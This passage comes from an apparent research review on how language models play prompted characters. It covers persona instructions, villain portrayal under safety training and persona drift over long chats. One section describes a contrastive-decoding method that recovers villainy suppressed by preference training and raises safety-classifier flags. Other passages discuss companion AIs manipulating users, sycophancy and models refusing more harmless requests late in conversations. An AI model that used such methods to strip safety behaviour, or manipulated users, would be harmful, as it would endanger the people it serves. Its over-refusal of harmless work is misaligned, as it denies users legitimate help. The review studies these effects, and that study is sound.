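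On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for real people. Expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people. Emotional language fell from 1.3%, the same as for people, to 0.7%, even though the prompt included an instruction to express frustration. The share of messages with a long dash rose from 59% to 73%, compared with 1.7% for people. Overall likeness to real customers dropped from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

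This prompt named behaviours without specifying how much of each to show, so it told the model to express more uncertainty when it already expressed enough. A stated amount might have prevented that, but a word like "high" would not, because it is open to interpretation. An author would do better to count how often a feature appears in a few test chats before writing an instruction about it.

Konnelly et al. had two colleagues compare transcripts from the two versions, ten pairs per model, without knowing which was which. They usually preferred the rate version for Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and mostly had no preference for Gemini 3.5 Flash with low reasoning. For the Frustrated Complainer, they leaned towards the adjective version, although the rate version had better automatic scores. Anger may be easier to play from a description than from stated rates of capitals and complaints, but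 with so few transcripts their preference could be chance.

The main experiment was also a pilot. Each customer had only five conversations per version with each agent, and the uncertainty ranges for individual agents overlap. The best evidence for the rate version is that the improvement recurred across agents and models from two developers.

### Where sample lines fit in

The Dialpad study tests example phrases only alongside adjectives and motives, so its result cannot show that stating rates works better than giving samples. The Anxious Inquirer's four phrases were also poor samples because they are complete, well-punctuated sentences like "Are you sure this is the right button to click?", with no "um" or "maybe". A model that copied their style perfectly would do badly on fillers and hedges. Samples helped a great deal in RoleLLM, where they came from scripts and carried the character's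 voice.

Samples alone also have limits. In *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), models given a few emails, blog posts or news articles by one writer, but no description of the style, struggled to imitate everyday authors.

Rates and samples might compensate for each other's weaknesses, since a rate tells the model how often to do something and a sample shows what it sounds like. For Agnes, the rates could be:

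> Agnes never apologises or says "maybe". She asks a question in about one reply in ten. About half her replies end with an order, and she does not give the same order twice in a row.

Her two sample lines fit this description, because one ends with "Wipe your feet" and the other ends without an order. If both ended with "Wipe your feet", they would contradict the stated rate, and the model might well say it in every reply.

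## Villains and other characters the model resists

Agnes Tull has so far been rude but harmless. Suppose her author now makes her a wrecker who puts out the lamp on stormy nights and sells the cargo that washes ashore. She can keep her short sentences and her "Wipe your feet", but she also has to want ships to sink and lie to every captain who calls. Developers train chat models to be honest and harmless, so a model may well keep her way of speaking but soften her malice and lying.

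### Two hundred villains

To measure how well models play bad people, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, took characters from COSER's collection of scenes from novels. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted them into four moral levels, and the researchers picked 200 from each. The prompt told the model that it was an expert actor and gave it the character's profile and a scene. A judge model then listed every inconsistency with the character's traits and graded each from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score was

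S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

where D is the sum of the grades, Dₘ is the worst single grade and T is the number of times the character spoke. The last term makes up for the extra chances of a mistake in a longer dialogue.

| Level | Characters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | Selfless people such as Jean Valjean | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | Well-meaning people with faults or questionable methods | 3.14 |
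| Egoists | People who put their own interests first | 2.71 |
| Villains | People who set out to do harm, such as Joffrey Baratheon | 2.62 |

Villains scored 0.59 lower than paragons, about the same as the drop in a character's score when the judge rates its worst mistake one point more severe. Most of the difference is between flawed characters and egoists, neither of whom has to be evil. Manipulative characters also become much more common between these two groups, rising from 6 of the 200 flawed characters to 135 of the egoists.

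In one scene, Maeve, a cunning fairy queen, tries to charm her way into a paranoid king's tower. GLM-4.6 wrote a tense battle of wits. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match in which she calls him an "arrogant fool" and he threatens to send her back "in pieces".

Yi and colleagues believe that safety training suppresses traits such as deceit. The models may also lack the skill to portray them. A manipulator has to want one thing, say another and plan several lines ahead, none of which is necessary for shouting. The scene with Maeve fits either explanation. Claude had no trouble with hostility, but its training could have discouraged deception more than anger.

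Step-by-step reasoning did not help models play villains or egoists. In seven models that can run with or without it, reasoning changed the villains' average from 2.59 to 2.57 and the egoists' from 2.74 to 2.69. Reasoning should have helped if planning were the problem, so this is modest evidence for suppression.

The scores for individual traits are harder to interpret. Among villains with typical villain traits, the hypocritical and deceitful ones lost the most points (3.55 and 3.54 on average), as expected if honesty training were the cause. But the 110 loyal paragons lost more (3.43) than the 181 cruel villains (3.33), and no developer trains a model to avoid loyalty, so some traits must be hard to portray for other reasons.

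Yi and colleagues also argue that strongly safety-trained models do worst at playing villains, citing the Claude models, which rank near the top of Chatbot Arena but much lower for villains. Comparing each model's villains with its own paragons is fairer. Without reasoning, the score fell from paragons to villains by 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.1, 0.72 for Grok 4 Fast, 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.61 for DeepSeek V3.1. These drops are too similar to show that Claude has a special problem with villains.

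### Goals suffer more than manners

Besides being less moral than a hero, a villain may be less famous or have a profile that is laid out differently. Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, separated these factors by writing profiles of 211 characters with the same 28 fields, from age and appearance to goals and moral standards. GPT-4o rated each profile's morality from 1 to 10, and those at 5 or below counted as immoral.

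GPT-4o judged five open models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-235B, Mistral Small 3.2, OLMo 3.1 32B and DeepSeek-V3.2) as they played the characters in two tests. The first was an interview of separate questions, scored out of 5. The second was an 18-turn scene with three characters, scored on a stricter scale, where the models averaged roughly 22 to 40. A scene counted as immoral if at least two of its characters were immoral.

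| Axis | Comparison | Difference in interviews | Difference in scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 102 invented characters against 109 from films, series and games | −0.07 to +0.01 | +1.7 to +4.5 |
| Structure | Continuous prose against labelled fields | −0.07 to +0.01 | −2.5 to +1.5 |
| Disposition | 105 immoral characters against 106 moral ones | −0.35 to −0.20 | −9.2 to −5.9 |

In the first two rows, models given a full profile played invented characters about as well as famous ones, and the format made little difference. This is encouraging for Agnes's author, but the profiles averaged nearly 600 words, so the result may not hold for a two-sentence description.

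The interview gap in the last row is misleading because almost all of it comes from one of the test's five criteria, "toxicity control", which gives lower marks to more toxic replies. A villain therefore loses marks for talking in character. With Qwen3-8B, moral characters scored 4.87 on this criterion and immoral ones scored 2.99. On the other four criteria, the two groups differed by at most 0.14 for every model.

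The scenes have no such criterion, so they are better evidence of a real problem. The size of the gap is less certain. Jun and colleagues report a gap of 9.2 points for DeepSeek-V3.2, but their detailed scores for the same test average to a gap of 5.2.

The drop in scores also depended on which fields of the character definition were dark. Scores held fairly steady when more of the characters had a dark personality, such as low agreeableness, and fell most when the characters had immoral goals and principles. If that applies to Agnes, the wrecker, she will stay curt but lose interest in sinking ships.

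A rewriting experiment supports this. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced moral characters' goals with immoral ones and left everything else alone, Qwen3-235B's score in scenes fell from 38.1 to 26.0. But the rewritten characters also scored lower than characters who had been immoral from the start, who scored 29.7. Part of the drop probably came from the contradiction of giving a kind person a cruel goal.

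The best evidence for suppression comes from OLMo, a model available at successive stages of training. Jun and colleagues tested it after training on example conversations and again after preference training, which taught it to favour the answers people liked better. Between the two stages, the part of the scene score that measures fidelity to the profile rose from 15.9 to 16.7 for moral characters but fell from 13.4 to 7.0 for immoral ones. Lack of skill is unlikely to explain the fall, because the model had portrayed the same immoral characters more faithfully one stage earlier.

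Preference training doesn't explain the whole gap, because moral characters were already 4.5 points ahead on the overall score before it, compared with 7.6 points afterwards. The earlier gap could come from lack of skill or from the example conversations, which also teach a model to be an assistant.

### Turning up the villainy

Jun and colleagues then tried to recover what training had suppressed. Their method, a form of contrastive decoding, runs the model twice for every token. One run uses the full profile, and the other uses a reduced profile without the immoral fields. The difference between the two predictions is what those fields contribute, and the method adds it again:

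z = z_full + α(z_full − z_reduced)

Each z is the logarithm of a token's probability, up to a constant, and α sets the strength. The researchers used α = 1.

Suppose a captain asks the wrecker Agnes whether her light is working. With her full profile, the model gives the lie "Yes" a probability of 30% and the truthful "No" 70%. Without her goal of sinking ships, "Yes" drops to 10% and "No" rises to 90%. At α = 1, each answer's new probability is proportional to the square of its probability with the full profile, divided by its probability without the goal. That gives 0.3² / 0.1 = 0.90 for "Yes" and 0.7² / 0.9 = 0.54 for "No", so the probability of the lie rises to 62%.

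A small classifier decides which fields to remove. For Sherlock Holmes's enemy Moriarty, it removes the goal of running a criminal empire but keeps his exceptional emotional control, which a decent person could share.

Fidelity for immoral characters rose from 6.4 to 14.4 with Qwen3-8B and from 15.8 to 24.4 with Mistral Small. Moral characters changed much less. The method teaches the models nothing new, so they must already have been able to portray villains at least somewhat more faithfully than they did. Human raters saw a smaller benefit. On a five-point scale, their average for immoral characters rose from 2.69 to 3.25 with Qwen3-8B, but only from 3.39 to 3.47 with Mistral Small. The judge model may have given higher scores partly because the villains were more exaggerated.

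Most authors cannot use this method, because it needs direct access to the model's probabilities. Anyone can write an instruction to stay in character, which Jun and colleagues also tested. They report that the instruction narrowed the gap between moral and immoral characters only by making the moral ones worse. Their figures for Qwen3-8B mostly fit this account. Scores for moral characters fell from 24.9 to 23.3, though scores for immoral ones also rose slightly, from 18.9 to 19.7.

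A more specific instruction than "deceitful" might work better, though these experiments did not test one. For example, "When a captain asks about the lamp, Agnes tells him it is lit" gives the model a particular lie to tell.

### What is left without the persona

In *RoleCDE*, Lai, Song and colleagues (2026) built nearly 24,000 dilemmas that set a role's values against ordinary ethics, and tested 17 models. Claude Haiku 4.5 took the role's side 13% of the time and GPT-4.1 59%, and only five models did so in more than half of cases. But GPT-4o wrote the role's values to oppose the ethical ones, so they don't always suit the role. In one example, a trade compliance officer has to decide whether to report a minor violation that could delay an urgent shipment, and reporting it seems like what someone in that job would do.

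The result also does not show what each model would have chosen with no role. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *ANIMASK*. They took 40 stories that the models had not seen in training, stopped each a little past the middle, and let a model play the main characters from there. The six models included GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Each character had a persona card much fuller than most authors would write. The card covered speech, values, relationships, memories, secrets, physical limits and rules for what the character does in particular situations. It came with a long-term motivation and a current goal. Sela, for example, is a shopkeeper's daughter in a town short of water. According to her card, she investigates persistently, cannot read fluently, and has secretly followed a woman for nine days.

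To remove the persona at a decision, the researchers replaced the profile with "You are a character in this story" and deleted the relationships and motivations. They kept the character's name, location, memories of events and the story so far, and ran the same request again. A judge model placed both actions on a five-step scale:

- yield (give way)
- hold (wait or avoid acting)
- press (pursue a goal by ordinary means)
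- oppose (openly resist someone)
- cross (use force, threats, theft or deception).

The judge also read the card, without seeing the action, and named the step it called for, sometimes accepting a neighbouring step as well.

For example, the lady of a manor orders Caspar, a visiting restorer, to wait in a separate room from his colleague Nell. With his character card, which calls for opposition, he refuses to leave Nell. Without the card, he walks towards the room and looks for exits.

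Such clear differences were uncommon. The analysis covers 2,824 decisions by characters whose interview answers still matched their cards. In 72% to 81% of these decisions, depending on the model, the action without a persona was already acceptable under the card. The persona changed the action to an acceptable one from a different step in 16% to 18% of decisions for five of the models, and in 7% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

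These figures are a minimum, because the story so far was written with the cards in place. Even without Caspar's card, the model can imitate his loyal behavior from earlier pages. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the persona's true effect lies between the measured changes and the share of all actions that fit the card, or between 17% and 86% for GPT-5.5. The scale also doesn't measure manner, so Agnes could press a visitor to leave with "Wipe your feet" or with a polite speech, and both would count as the same action.

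Gemini models also responded least to their personas in the Dialpad experiments. A technical fault could have explained that result, but here the persona evidently reached the model, because Gemini's characters averaged 96 out of 100 when interviewed about their traits.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model sets a ceiling on how far a character will go. The next table combines all six models.

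| Step the card calls for | Character takes it with the card | Character takes it without the card | Character does something weaker, with the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 67% | 59% | 0% |
| Hold | 69% | 66% | 3% |
| Press | 86% | 80% | 3% |
| Oppose | 85% | 70% | 8% |
| Cross | 80% | 66% | 20% |

The 20% in the last row may not show strong resistance to wrongdoing, because "cross" is the top of the scale and any action that misses it must land lower. Characters followed a call to cross a line nearly as often as a call to press or oppose, and more often than a call to yield or hold. This pattern looks as much like a pull towards the middle of the scale as a ceiling effect. GPT-5.5 is the exception, since its characters followed only 64% of the calls to cross a line.

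The endings are better evidence of caution. Of the 40 original stories, 39 resolve their central conflict, while only 7 of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved. In one script, a secretary receives an offer that would save her cousin. She accepts in the original, but in all six models' replays she neither accepts nor refuses. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it allowed hesitation and waiting and prohibited adding drama for its own sake. Poor plotting could also produce these stalemates, so they do not show whether the cause is training or lack of skill.

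A model can affirm a villain's values in an interview and still not act on them. Claude Sonnet 5 played Isolde Varne, the lady of the manor, who puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. It affirmed this in every interview, scoring 100 each time. But when her card later called for force, she backed down, just as the model did without her card. An author can run a similar check in SillyTavern by replacing the description with a neutral sentence and regenerating a reply at a point where the character has to choose. If the wrecker Agnes warns the captain either way, her goal is having no effect there.

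### Why a developer may want some resistance

Maeve manipulates a king in a novel, but on a chat site the user is the only person she can manipulate. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of AI companions, identifies three factors that shape the risk to users: the companion's personality, the pattern of the conversation, and any depression, loneliness or anxiety the user already has.

Training a model to play villains better can also make it less safe in general. *The Rise of Darkness* (2025) classed 21 of RoleLLM's 95 English characters as villains and trained a small Llama model on mixtures with anywhere from none to half of the dialogue coming from villains. As the villains' share rose, the model's scores for style and knowledge of the character improved steadily, but its safety scores fell. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) trained a separate model for each of 95 characters and found that the safety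 risk varied with the character's traits, which makes it hard to use one safeguard for all of them.

Contrastive decoding had a smaller downside. With Qwen3-8B, a safety classifier flagged 0.30% of the immoral characters' lines without it and 0.69% with it. With Mistral Small, the share rose from 0.22% to 0.50%. Although these rates more than doubled, over 99% of the villains' lines still passed, so much of the models' resistance seems to suppress villainy that the classifier would have allowed. Jun and colleagues point out that their characters talked only to other models, and that a malicious user could steer an immoral character towards real harm. They also judged one line at a time, which would miss a character who wears someone down over weeks.

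A developer therefore has good reason to stop a companion from manipulating its user, but much less reason to stop Agnes from lying to an imaginary captain. The same sentence can do either, so the model has to infer from the conversation who is being deceived.

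## How well prompted personas last in long conversations

A model can play Agnes Tull well for ten minutes and still fall out of character by the end of the evening. Most of the experiments so far would have missed this, because they scored single answers or fairly short scenes. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) followed eight characters through conversations of 102 rounds, each consisting of one user message and one reply. That is longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with ChatGPT. People may chat longer with characters than they do when they want help with a task, so 102 rounds could be less extreme for roleplay.

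### Interviews and errands

The eight characters came from RoleLLM's collection: the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt, the conceited hunter Gaston, the computer HAL 9000, the witch Mary Sibley, the office manager Michael Scott, the socialite Blair Waldorf, the pregnant teenager Juno MacGuff and the shrewd ruler Queen Catherine. Each had a system prompt with a roughly 100-word description and four instructions, one of which was to stay in character and never admit to being an AI. Three descriptions end with a catchphrase, but none of the eight includes sample dialogue. The results therefore apply to short persona prompts, and whether sample lines would help a character last remains untested here.

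Seven models played the characters: two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model also held the same conversations without a persona, as a baseline.

The researchers used two kinds of conversation. In persona-directed conversations, the user interviewed the character, with questions such as "What is your favorite book or author?" In goal-oriented conversations, the user made requests that real people had made to chatbots, such as for a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon. The researchers fixed all the user's messages in advance, so the user never reacted to anything the character said.

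Luz de Araujo and colleagues wanted to ask each character hundreds of test questions at several points in a conversation. Asking them one after another would have changed the conversation, and generating a new conversation for each question would have cost too much. So they saved each conversation, cut it at ten evenly spaced points from round 0 to round 102, and asked each question at the end of a fresh copy of the shortened conversation. They call this dialogue conditioning. For example, one copy of Lestat's first 34 rounds might end with a question about his past, and another with a request to convert a number to binary.

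| Quality | Material | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity during the conversation | The replies in the saved conversations | A judge model's grades from 1 to 5 for knowledge, style and staying in character |
| Personality | 44 interview questions | Distance from the character's known profile, and from the baseline's |
| Answers about the character | 129 to 272 questions per character | How often the judge preferred the answer to a reference answer |
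| Following instructions | 310 general tasks, and 294 tasks with strict rules | The judge's preference for the general tasks, a program for the strict ones |
| Safety | 450 requests, some harmful and some that only sound harmful | Share refused |

One of the researchers graded 250 answers to check the judge. On fidelity during the conversation, their grades matched 64% of the time and were within one point 94% of the time. This agreement is good enough for averages over thousands of replies, but not for any single reply.

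### What is left after a hundred rounds

Fidelity fell in both kinds of conversation, but much sooner in the goal-oriented ones. By round 7, the goal-oriented replies were significantly less faithful than at the start, and they never recovered. In the interviews, the drop became significant only in the final rounds. From round 14 onwards, the goal-oriented replies were significantly less faithful than the interview replies.

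The context window does not explain the decline. The longest conversations were 60,000 to 110,000 tokens, depending on the model, and all of them fit within the window, so the whole persona prompt was still there. The difference between the two kinds of conversation also remained at equal token counts.

Some of that difference may come from the questions. A request for a shortbread recipe gives Gaston less chance to boast than a question about his childhood, and a few of the real requests, such as "Who made you?", make it easy for the model to answer as an AI. But if the questions explained the whole gap, it should have been clear from the first few rounds.

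The test questions make a fairer comparison because they were the same after both kinds of conversation. The characters' personalities moved closer to the baseline after errands than after interviews, but answers about the character's own life got worse by about the same amount after both. Errands probably weaken a persona faster than interviews do, but the difference is probably smaller than the grades for the conversations suggest.

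As the characters faded, the models returned to their usual behaviour. The researchers used a program to find word patterns that distinguished a model's replies in character from its baseline replies. For Gaston on Gemini, the character's patterns included "Magnificent" and the baseline's included "As an AI". Over the conversation, the character's patterns became rarer and the baseline's became more common. By the last round, the program found 41% fewer distinguishing patterns than at the start (95% confidence interval: 37% to 46%).

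Cold characters seem to fade like this too. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) compared sarcastic and cold personas with the default behaviour of the same DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT models. The sarcastic persona became less hostile over time, especially on DeepSeek and GPT. The cold persona became warmer on all three, and on DeepSeek it moved more than one and a half times as far towards the model's default as it did on Gemini or GPT.

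A chatbot may drift only so far from its assigned character. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that models' drift levelled off in rewriting tasks and simulated customer service. That work did not involve characters, but a drifting character could plausibly settle into the model's default persona.

Larger models kept their characters better. Luz de Araujo and colleagues sorted the models into three size classes and estimated that each step up in size reduced the loss on questions about the character by about 18 points. Gemini, the only model in the top class, still declined significantly, and its result may owe as much to Google's training as to its size.

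A newer test suggests that staying consistent over long conversations was still difficult in 2026. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) had models continue interactive stories and counted how many stories avoided contradicting something already established. GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested, kept 42% of its stories free of contradictions through 20 turns, while Kimi-K2.5 lasted fewer than three turns on average. Across all the models, only 3.5% of stories reached 100 turns. The test is strict, since a single contradiction ends the story, and it measures facts and plot more than voice, so a character could fail it and still sound right.

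### What a character costs in other abilities

At the start of a conversation, models with a persona followed instructions less well than the same models without one. In the interviews, their scores on general tasks then rose until they matched the baseline. Luz de Araujo and colleagues conclude that staying in character trades off with following instructions, and that scores improved because the models lost the character. In the goal-oriented conversations, scores rose at first and later fell, both with and without a persona. The researchers suggest that constant changes of subject distracted the models.

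The evidence for the trade-off is better than the evidence that it eases over time. On general tasks, the judge's agreement with the human grader was only 0.12, where 0 is chance, partly because both answers were often equally good. The strict tasks avoid this problem because a program can check a rule such as using four different coordinating conjunctions. Models with a persona were less accurate on those tasks too, in most rounds. But in the interviews, their accuracy on strict tasks rose and fell without a clear trend, so the evidence for improvement over time comes mainly from the judge's less reliable assessments of general tasks.

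A low score here need not be a fault for a roleplay author, because the judge had instructions to put accuracy before character in the general tasks. If someone asked Agnes to convert a number to binary and she answered "Ask the gulls", she would lose to a polite, correct answer.

Safety also changed. At first, models with a persona were more likely than the baseline to answer harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones. As the conversations went on, they refused more of the harmful requests, until they were about as cautious as the baseline. After long interviews, they also refused more of the harmless ones. Gemma 3 27B, playing Mary Sibley, was at first willing to discuss how to stage a massacre for a television show. After 102 rounds it refused, "even for a fictional TV show". A developer might welcome some of this extra caution, but it would make a villain less convincing.

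### Eight rounds between two chatbots

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had already found drift in much shorter conversations. They had two copies of the same chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. One might be told to reply only in French, for example, and the other to be full of joy. Then they went back to each round, replaced one chatbot's message with a test question, and used a program to score how well the other's answer followed its system prompt.

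Li and colleagues wrote 100 such prompts, some of which described characters, and ran 200 conversations with random pairs of them. By the end of the eight rounds, Llama 2 70B followed its own prompt significantly less well and had begun to follow its partner's. GPT-3.5 did better but still lost 10%. The researchers ruled out the other chatbot's instruction as the cause of this drift by running conversations in which it had none. Both models are long out of date, so the speed of the decline is a poor guide to how a current model would behave, but the researchers' explanation is still relevant.

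A language model uses a mechanism called attention to decide how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. It has many attention heads working in parallel, and each head gives every earlier token a weight. The weights in a head always add up to 1, so if one part of the text gets more, the rest gets less. The system prompt's share is

π = α₁ + α₂ + … + αₛ

where αᵢ is the weight on the i-th token and the system prompt takes up the first s tokens. Every round adds new tokens that take some of the weight, while the prompt stays the same length. Its share therefore shrinks, unless the model gives the prompt's tokens more and more weight relative to the rest. With a smaller share, the prompt contributes less to each new token and the conversation contributes more.

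The weights in the table below are invented for illustration. The table assumes that Agnes's definition is 150 tokens long and that each round adds a 50-token message and a 150-token reply. The third column weights all tokens equally, while the last gives each token of the definition ten times the weight of any other token.

| Round | Tokens when the reply begins | Definition's share, equal weights | Definition's share, tenfold weight |
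|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 75% | 97% |
| 8 | 1,600 | 9% | 51% |
| 40 | 8,000 | 2% | 16% |
| 102 | 20,400 | 0.7% | 7% |

Extra weight delays the decline but doesn't stop it. If Agnes keeps to her one or two short sentences, the text grows more slowly and her definition remains a larger share of it.

In a real model, the prompt's share of attention falls less smoothly than this. Li and colleagues tracked one attention head in a smaller Llama 2 model over 12 conversations. The prompt's share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between one reply and the next. With equal weights, it would have fallen with every token, including the model's own. Their explanation, based on a simplified mathematical model, is that a model's own text stays close to what the prompt has set up, while the other speaker brings in unrelated material that draws attention away. If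 so, a visitor who sends Agnes long messages on many subjects would weaken her persona faster than one who says little.

Li and colleagues call their account a hypothesis. The fall in attention and the drift happened together, which does not prove that one caused the other, and they measured the two in models of different sizes. Forcing the model to give its prompt more attention made it follow the prompt better, which is stronger evidence. But a small share of attention can still have a large effect, since a model needs only one word of a long prompt to get the name of Agnes's dog right.

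### What the conversation carries

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* reports that, in 4,416 trials with 12 models, compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while compliance with instructions to do something stayed at 100%. A shrinking share of attention does not fully explain this difference, because it should make all the instructions in a prompt fade together. When a model follows a positive instruction, the result also stays in the conversation as an example for its next reply, whereas obeying a prohibition leaves no example.

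The models in that study were agents working under a policy document, so the figures may not carry over to characters. If the pattern does, Agnes would still be mentioning the tide long after she had started to apologise. The pattern would also help explain why Gaston lasted longer in interviews. Each boastful answer there added another example of Gaston to the conversation, while each recipe without boasting added an example of an assistant.

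Jun and colleagues have some evidence that a character's own lines influence its replies more in longer conversations. They compared roleplay scenes of 6 to 24 turns. A measure of how much the replies drew on the dialogue so far was half as high in the longest scenes as in the shortest. A measure of how much the replies depended on the model's own output was about a tenth higher. Both changes appeared for famous and invented characters.

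A software fault provided a more extreme test by removing a personal assistant's persona prompt altogether. In February 2026, an agent named Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, answered its user's greeting by referring to Paul as somebody else. The software had sent the persona only with the first request of each session, according to *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026). Fraile Navarro first suspected the automated status checks that the agent had been answering all day, but 46 attempts to reproduce the fault with the persona in the system prompt all failed, including a replay of the original conversation.

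Without the persona, 37 of 40 test sessions failed after 1 to 15 status checks, and more checks did not make failure more likely. However, when a conversation with a person had given the agent plenty to say as Paul, it kept the identity in all 20 sessions after the persona was removed. A conversation can evidently keep an agent in character without the persona, at least for one more reply. Attention to the prompt can't easily explain this, since the persona prompt was gone.

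Recovery could also be superficial. In some of the sessions that went wrong, the agent began chatting normally again after the user contradicted it. Fraile Navarro then asked "who am I talking to right now?", and only 1 of 18 such agents answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 whose persona had stayed in the prompt. An author who checks only whether the chat still flows could miss that a character has lost its persona in the same way.

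These tests were much shorter than 102 rounds, so they do not contradict the slow decline that Luz de Araujo and colleagues found. They suggest that repetition alone does little to weaken a persona that a current model receives with every request.

### Drift in the opposite direction

A roleplay user worries that Agnes will turn into an assistant. Lu and colleagues studied the reverse, an assistant turning into something else, and measured it inside the model. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, and recorded their activations while they answered 240 questions. They then computed

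a = mean(activations as the assistant) − mean(activations in a role)

This direction is called the Assistant Axis. The further a reply's activations lie along it, the more the model is acting as its default assistant. Personas like consultants and reviewers lie near the assistant end, while ghosts and bards lie near the opposite end.

Next, each model talked to a simulated user for up to 15 turns, with no system prompt. There were 100 conversations on each of four subjects. When the user wanted help with coding or writing, the model drifted only slightly and stayed within the assistant's usual range. When the user talked through emotional problems, as in therapy, or discussed whether an AI is aware of itself, the model moved far towards the other end. All three models did this, whichever of three other models played the user.

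Models stayed in their assistant persona when users asked for limited tasks, technical explanations or corrections to a text. These requests resemble the tasks that gradually weakened the characters in *Persistent Personas?*. If the same effects hold for a model that starts out as Agnes, a request for a packing list should move it towards the assistant persona, while a question about the night the lamp failed should move it away. Lu and colleagues did not test this, because their models did not start out with an assigned character.

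A model's position on the axis also depended heavily on the latest message. The meaning of that message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The model seems to respond to each message more than it drifts steadily in one direction. However, the latest message depends partly on earlier ones, since people tend to confide more as a conversation goes on.

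A single question about the lamp might therefore bring Agnes back after an hour of packing lists. In the longer experiment, however, answers to questions about a character's own life got worse as the conversation grew, even in interviews that had been about the character throughout. The latest message evidently matters a great deal, but the earlier conversation still has an effect.

Fifteen turns may also be too few to show that coding conversations don't cause drift. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models on long coding sessions and found that the assistant persona drifted substantially in some of them. Some models drifted almost immediately and others after tens of steps, while one hardly changed over as many as 1,500. The drift appeared mainly in the models' tone and self-descriptions, and hardly at all in their answers to factual questions. However, the models were continuing sessions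 that Claude had produced, so some of the apparent drift may have been other models adopting Claude's manner.

### How much the other speaker matters

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, measured how far one model takes on another's manner. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each, one arguing for and the other against. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation usually ended in a style typical of that model, whatever the topic. Ko and Geiping compare this to an attractor, a state that a system keeps returning to. The models still ended up in distinct styles when the researchers removed the opposing roles.

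Then the researchers paired different models. They converted each final reply into a vector and computed how far model A had moved towards its partner B:

pull = (m − a) · (b − a) / |b − a|²

Here m is the vector for A's last reply when it debates B, and a and b are the vectors for A's and B's last replies when each debates itself. A pull of 0 means that A did not move towards B, and 1 means that it moved all the way. The average pull was 0.665 for GPT-4.1 nano and 0.266 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

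These figures are probably somewhat too high. If a model's debate with itself happens to end unusually far from the partner, almost any other ending will look like movement towards the partner. A simpler measure avoids this bias by comparing the distance between the two speakers with the distance between their separate debates. On average, pairing two models brought their last replies 23.6% closer together. Pairs ranged from 68% closer for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to very slightly further apart for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash.

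Models also picked up particular habits from their partners. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners did so more than when they debated copies of themselves. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 made their partners more flattering. If an author tests Agnes by having another model play the visitor, the results could therefore reflect the visitor's habits as well as hers.

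A chatbot playing a client can take over the role of the adviser it is talking to, which Luo and Laban call echoing. Human annotators found echoing in 82% of the conversations they checked when GPT-4o mini played both roles, but in 12% when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the client and GPT-4o mini played the adviser. Echoing depended more on which model played the client than on which played the adviser. GPT-4o mini's clients echoed in at least 57% of conversations with any adviser, while the other two models' clients did so in at most 41%.

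Luo and Laban then changed only how the software labelled the history, so that it marked each model's own lines as its own and the other lines as its partner's. After this change, the annotators found no echoing. So echoing seems to have come largely from confusion about who had said what. A chat between one person and one model should have less echoing, provided the software marks the roles correctly.

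*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) suggests that sycophancy, a model's trained tendency to give users the response they expect or like, may also add to the loss of persona. If a visitor keeps thanking Agnes for her kindness, the model may well start to play her as kind.

No experiment has varied length, topic and partner together, so ranking them is a matter of judgement. *Persistent Personas?* shows that characters can drift without a partner who reacts to them, since its characters drifted while answering a fixed list of questions. Topic made the largest visible difference there, moving the first significant decline from the final rounds to round 7. Length also had its own effect, because answers about the character got worse whatever the topic. For someone chatting alone with Agnes, topic probably matters most. Forty rounds of help with a job application are likely to weaken her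 persona more than forty rounds about the lamp, although her answers about herself would probably get worse in both.

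## A test of reminders during the conversation

If Agnes Tull has started acting like an assistant after forty rounds of help with a job application, her author can start a new chat or try to restore her character in the old one. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, published in September 2026, Nicolas Leins and colleagues in Berlin tested five automatic ways to correct a character during a conversation.

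### Students who lose their symptoms

The characters were students with ADHD, each telling a friend about the school day. ADHD suited the test because it has well-defined symptoms and an established rating scale, and because the team had already seen models gradually stop showing those symptoms. The 164-word persona prompt had two versions, identical except that one student "often" loses focus, misplaces things and interrupts people, while the other does so "sometimes".

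GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B played the two students, and DeepSeek also played the friend, who asked short, open questions. Each model played each student 25 times in each of six conditions, for a total of 1,200 conversations. Each conversation had 28 turns, counting every message as a turn, so the student spoke 14 times.

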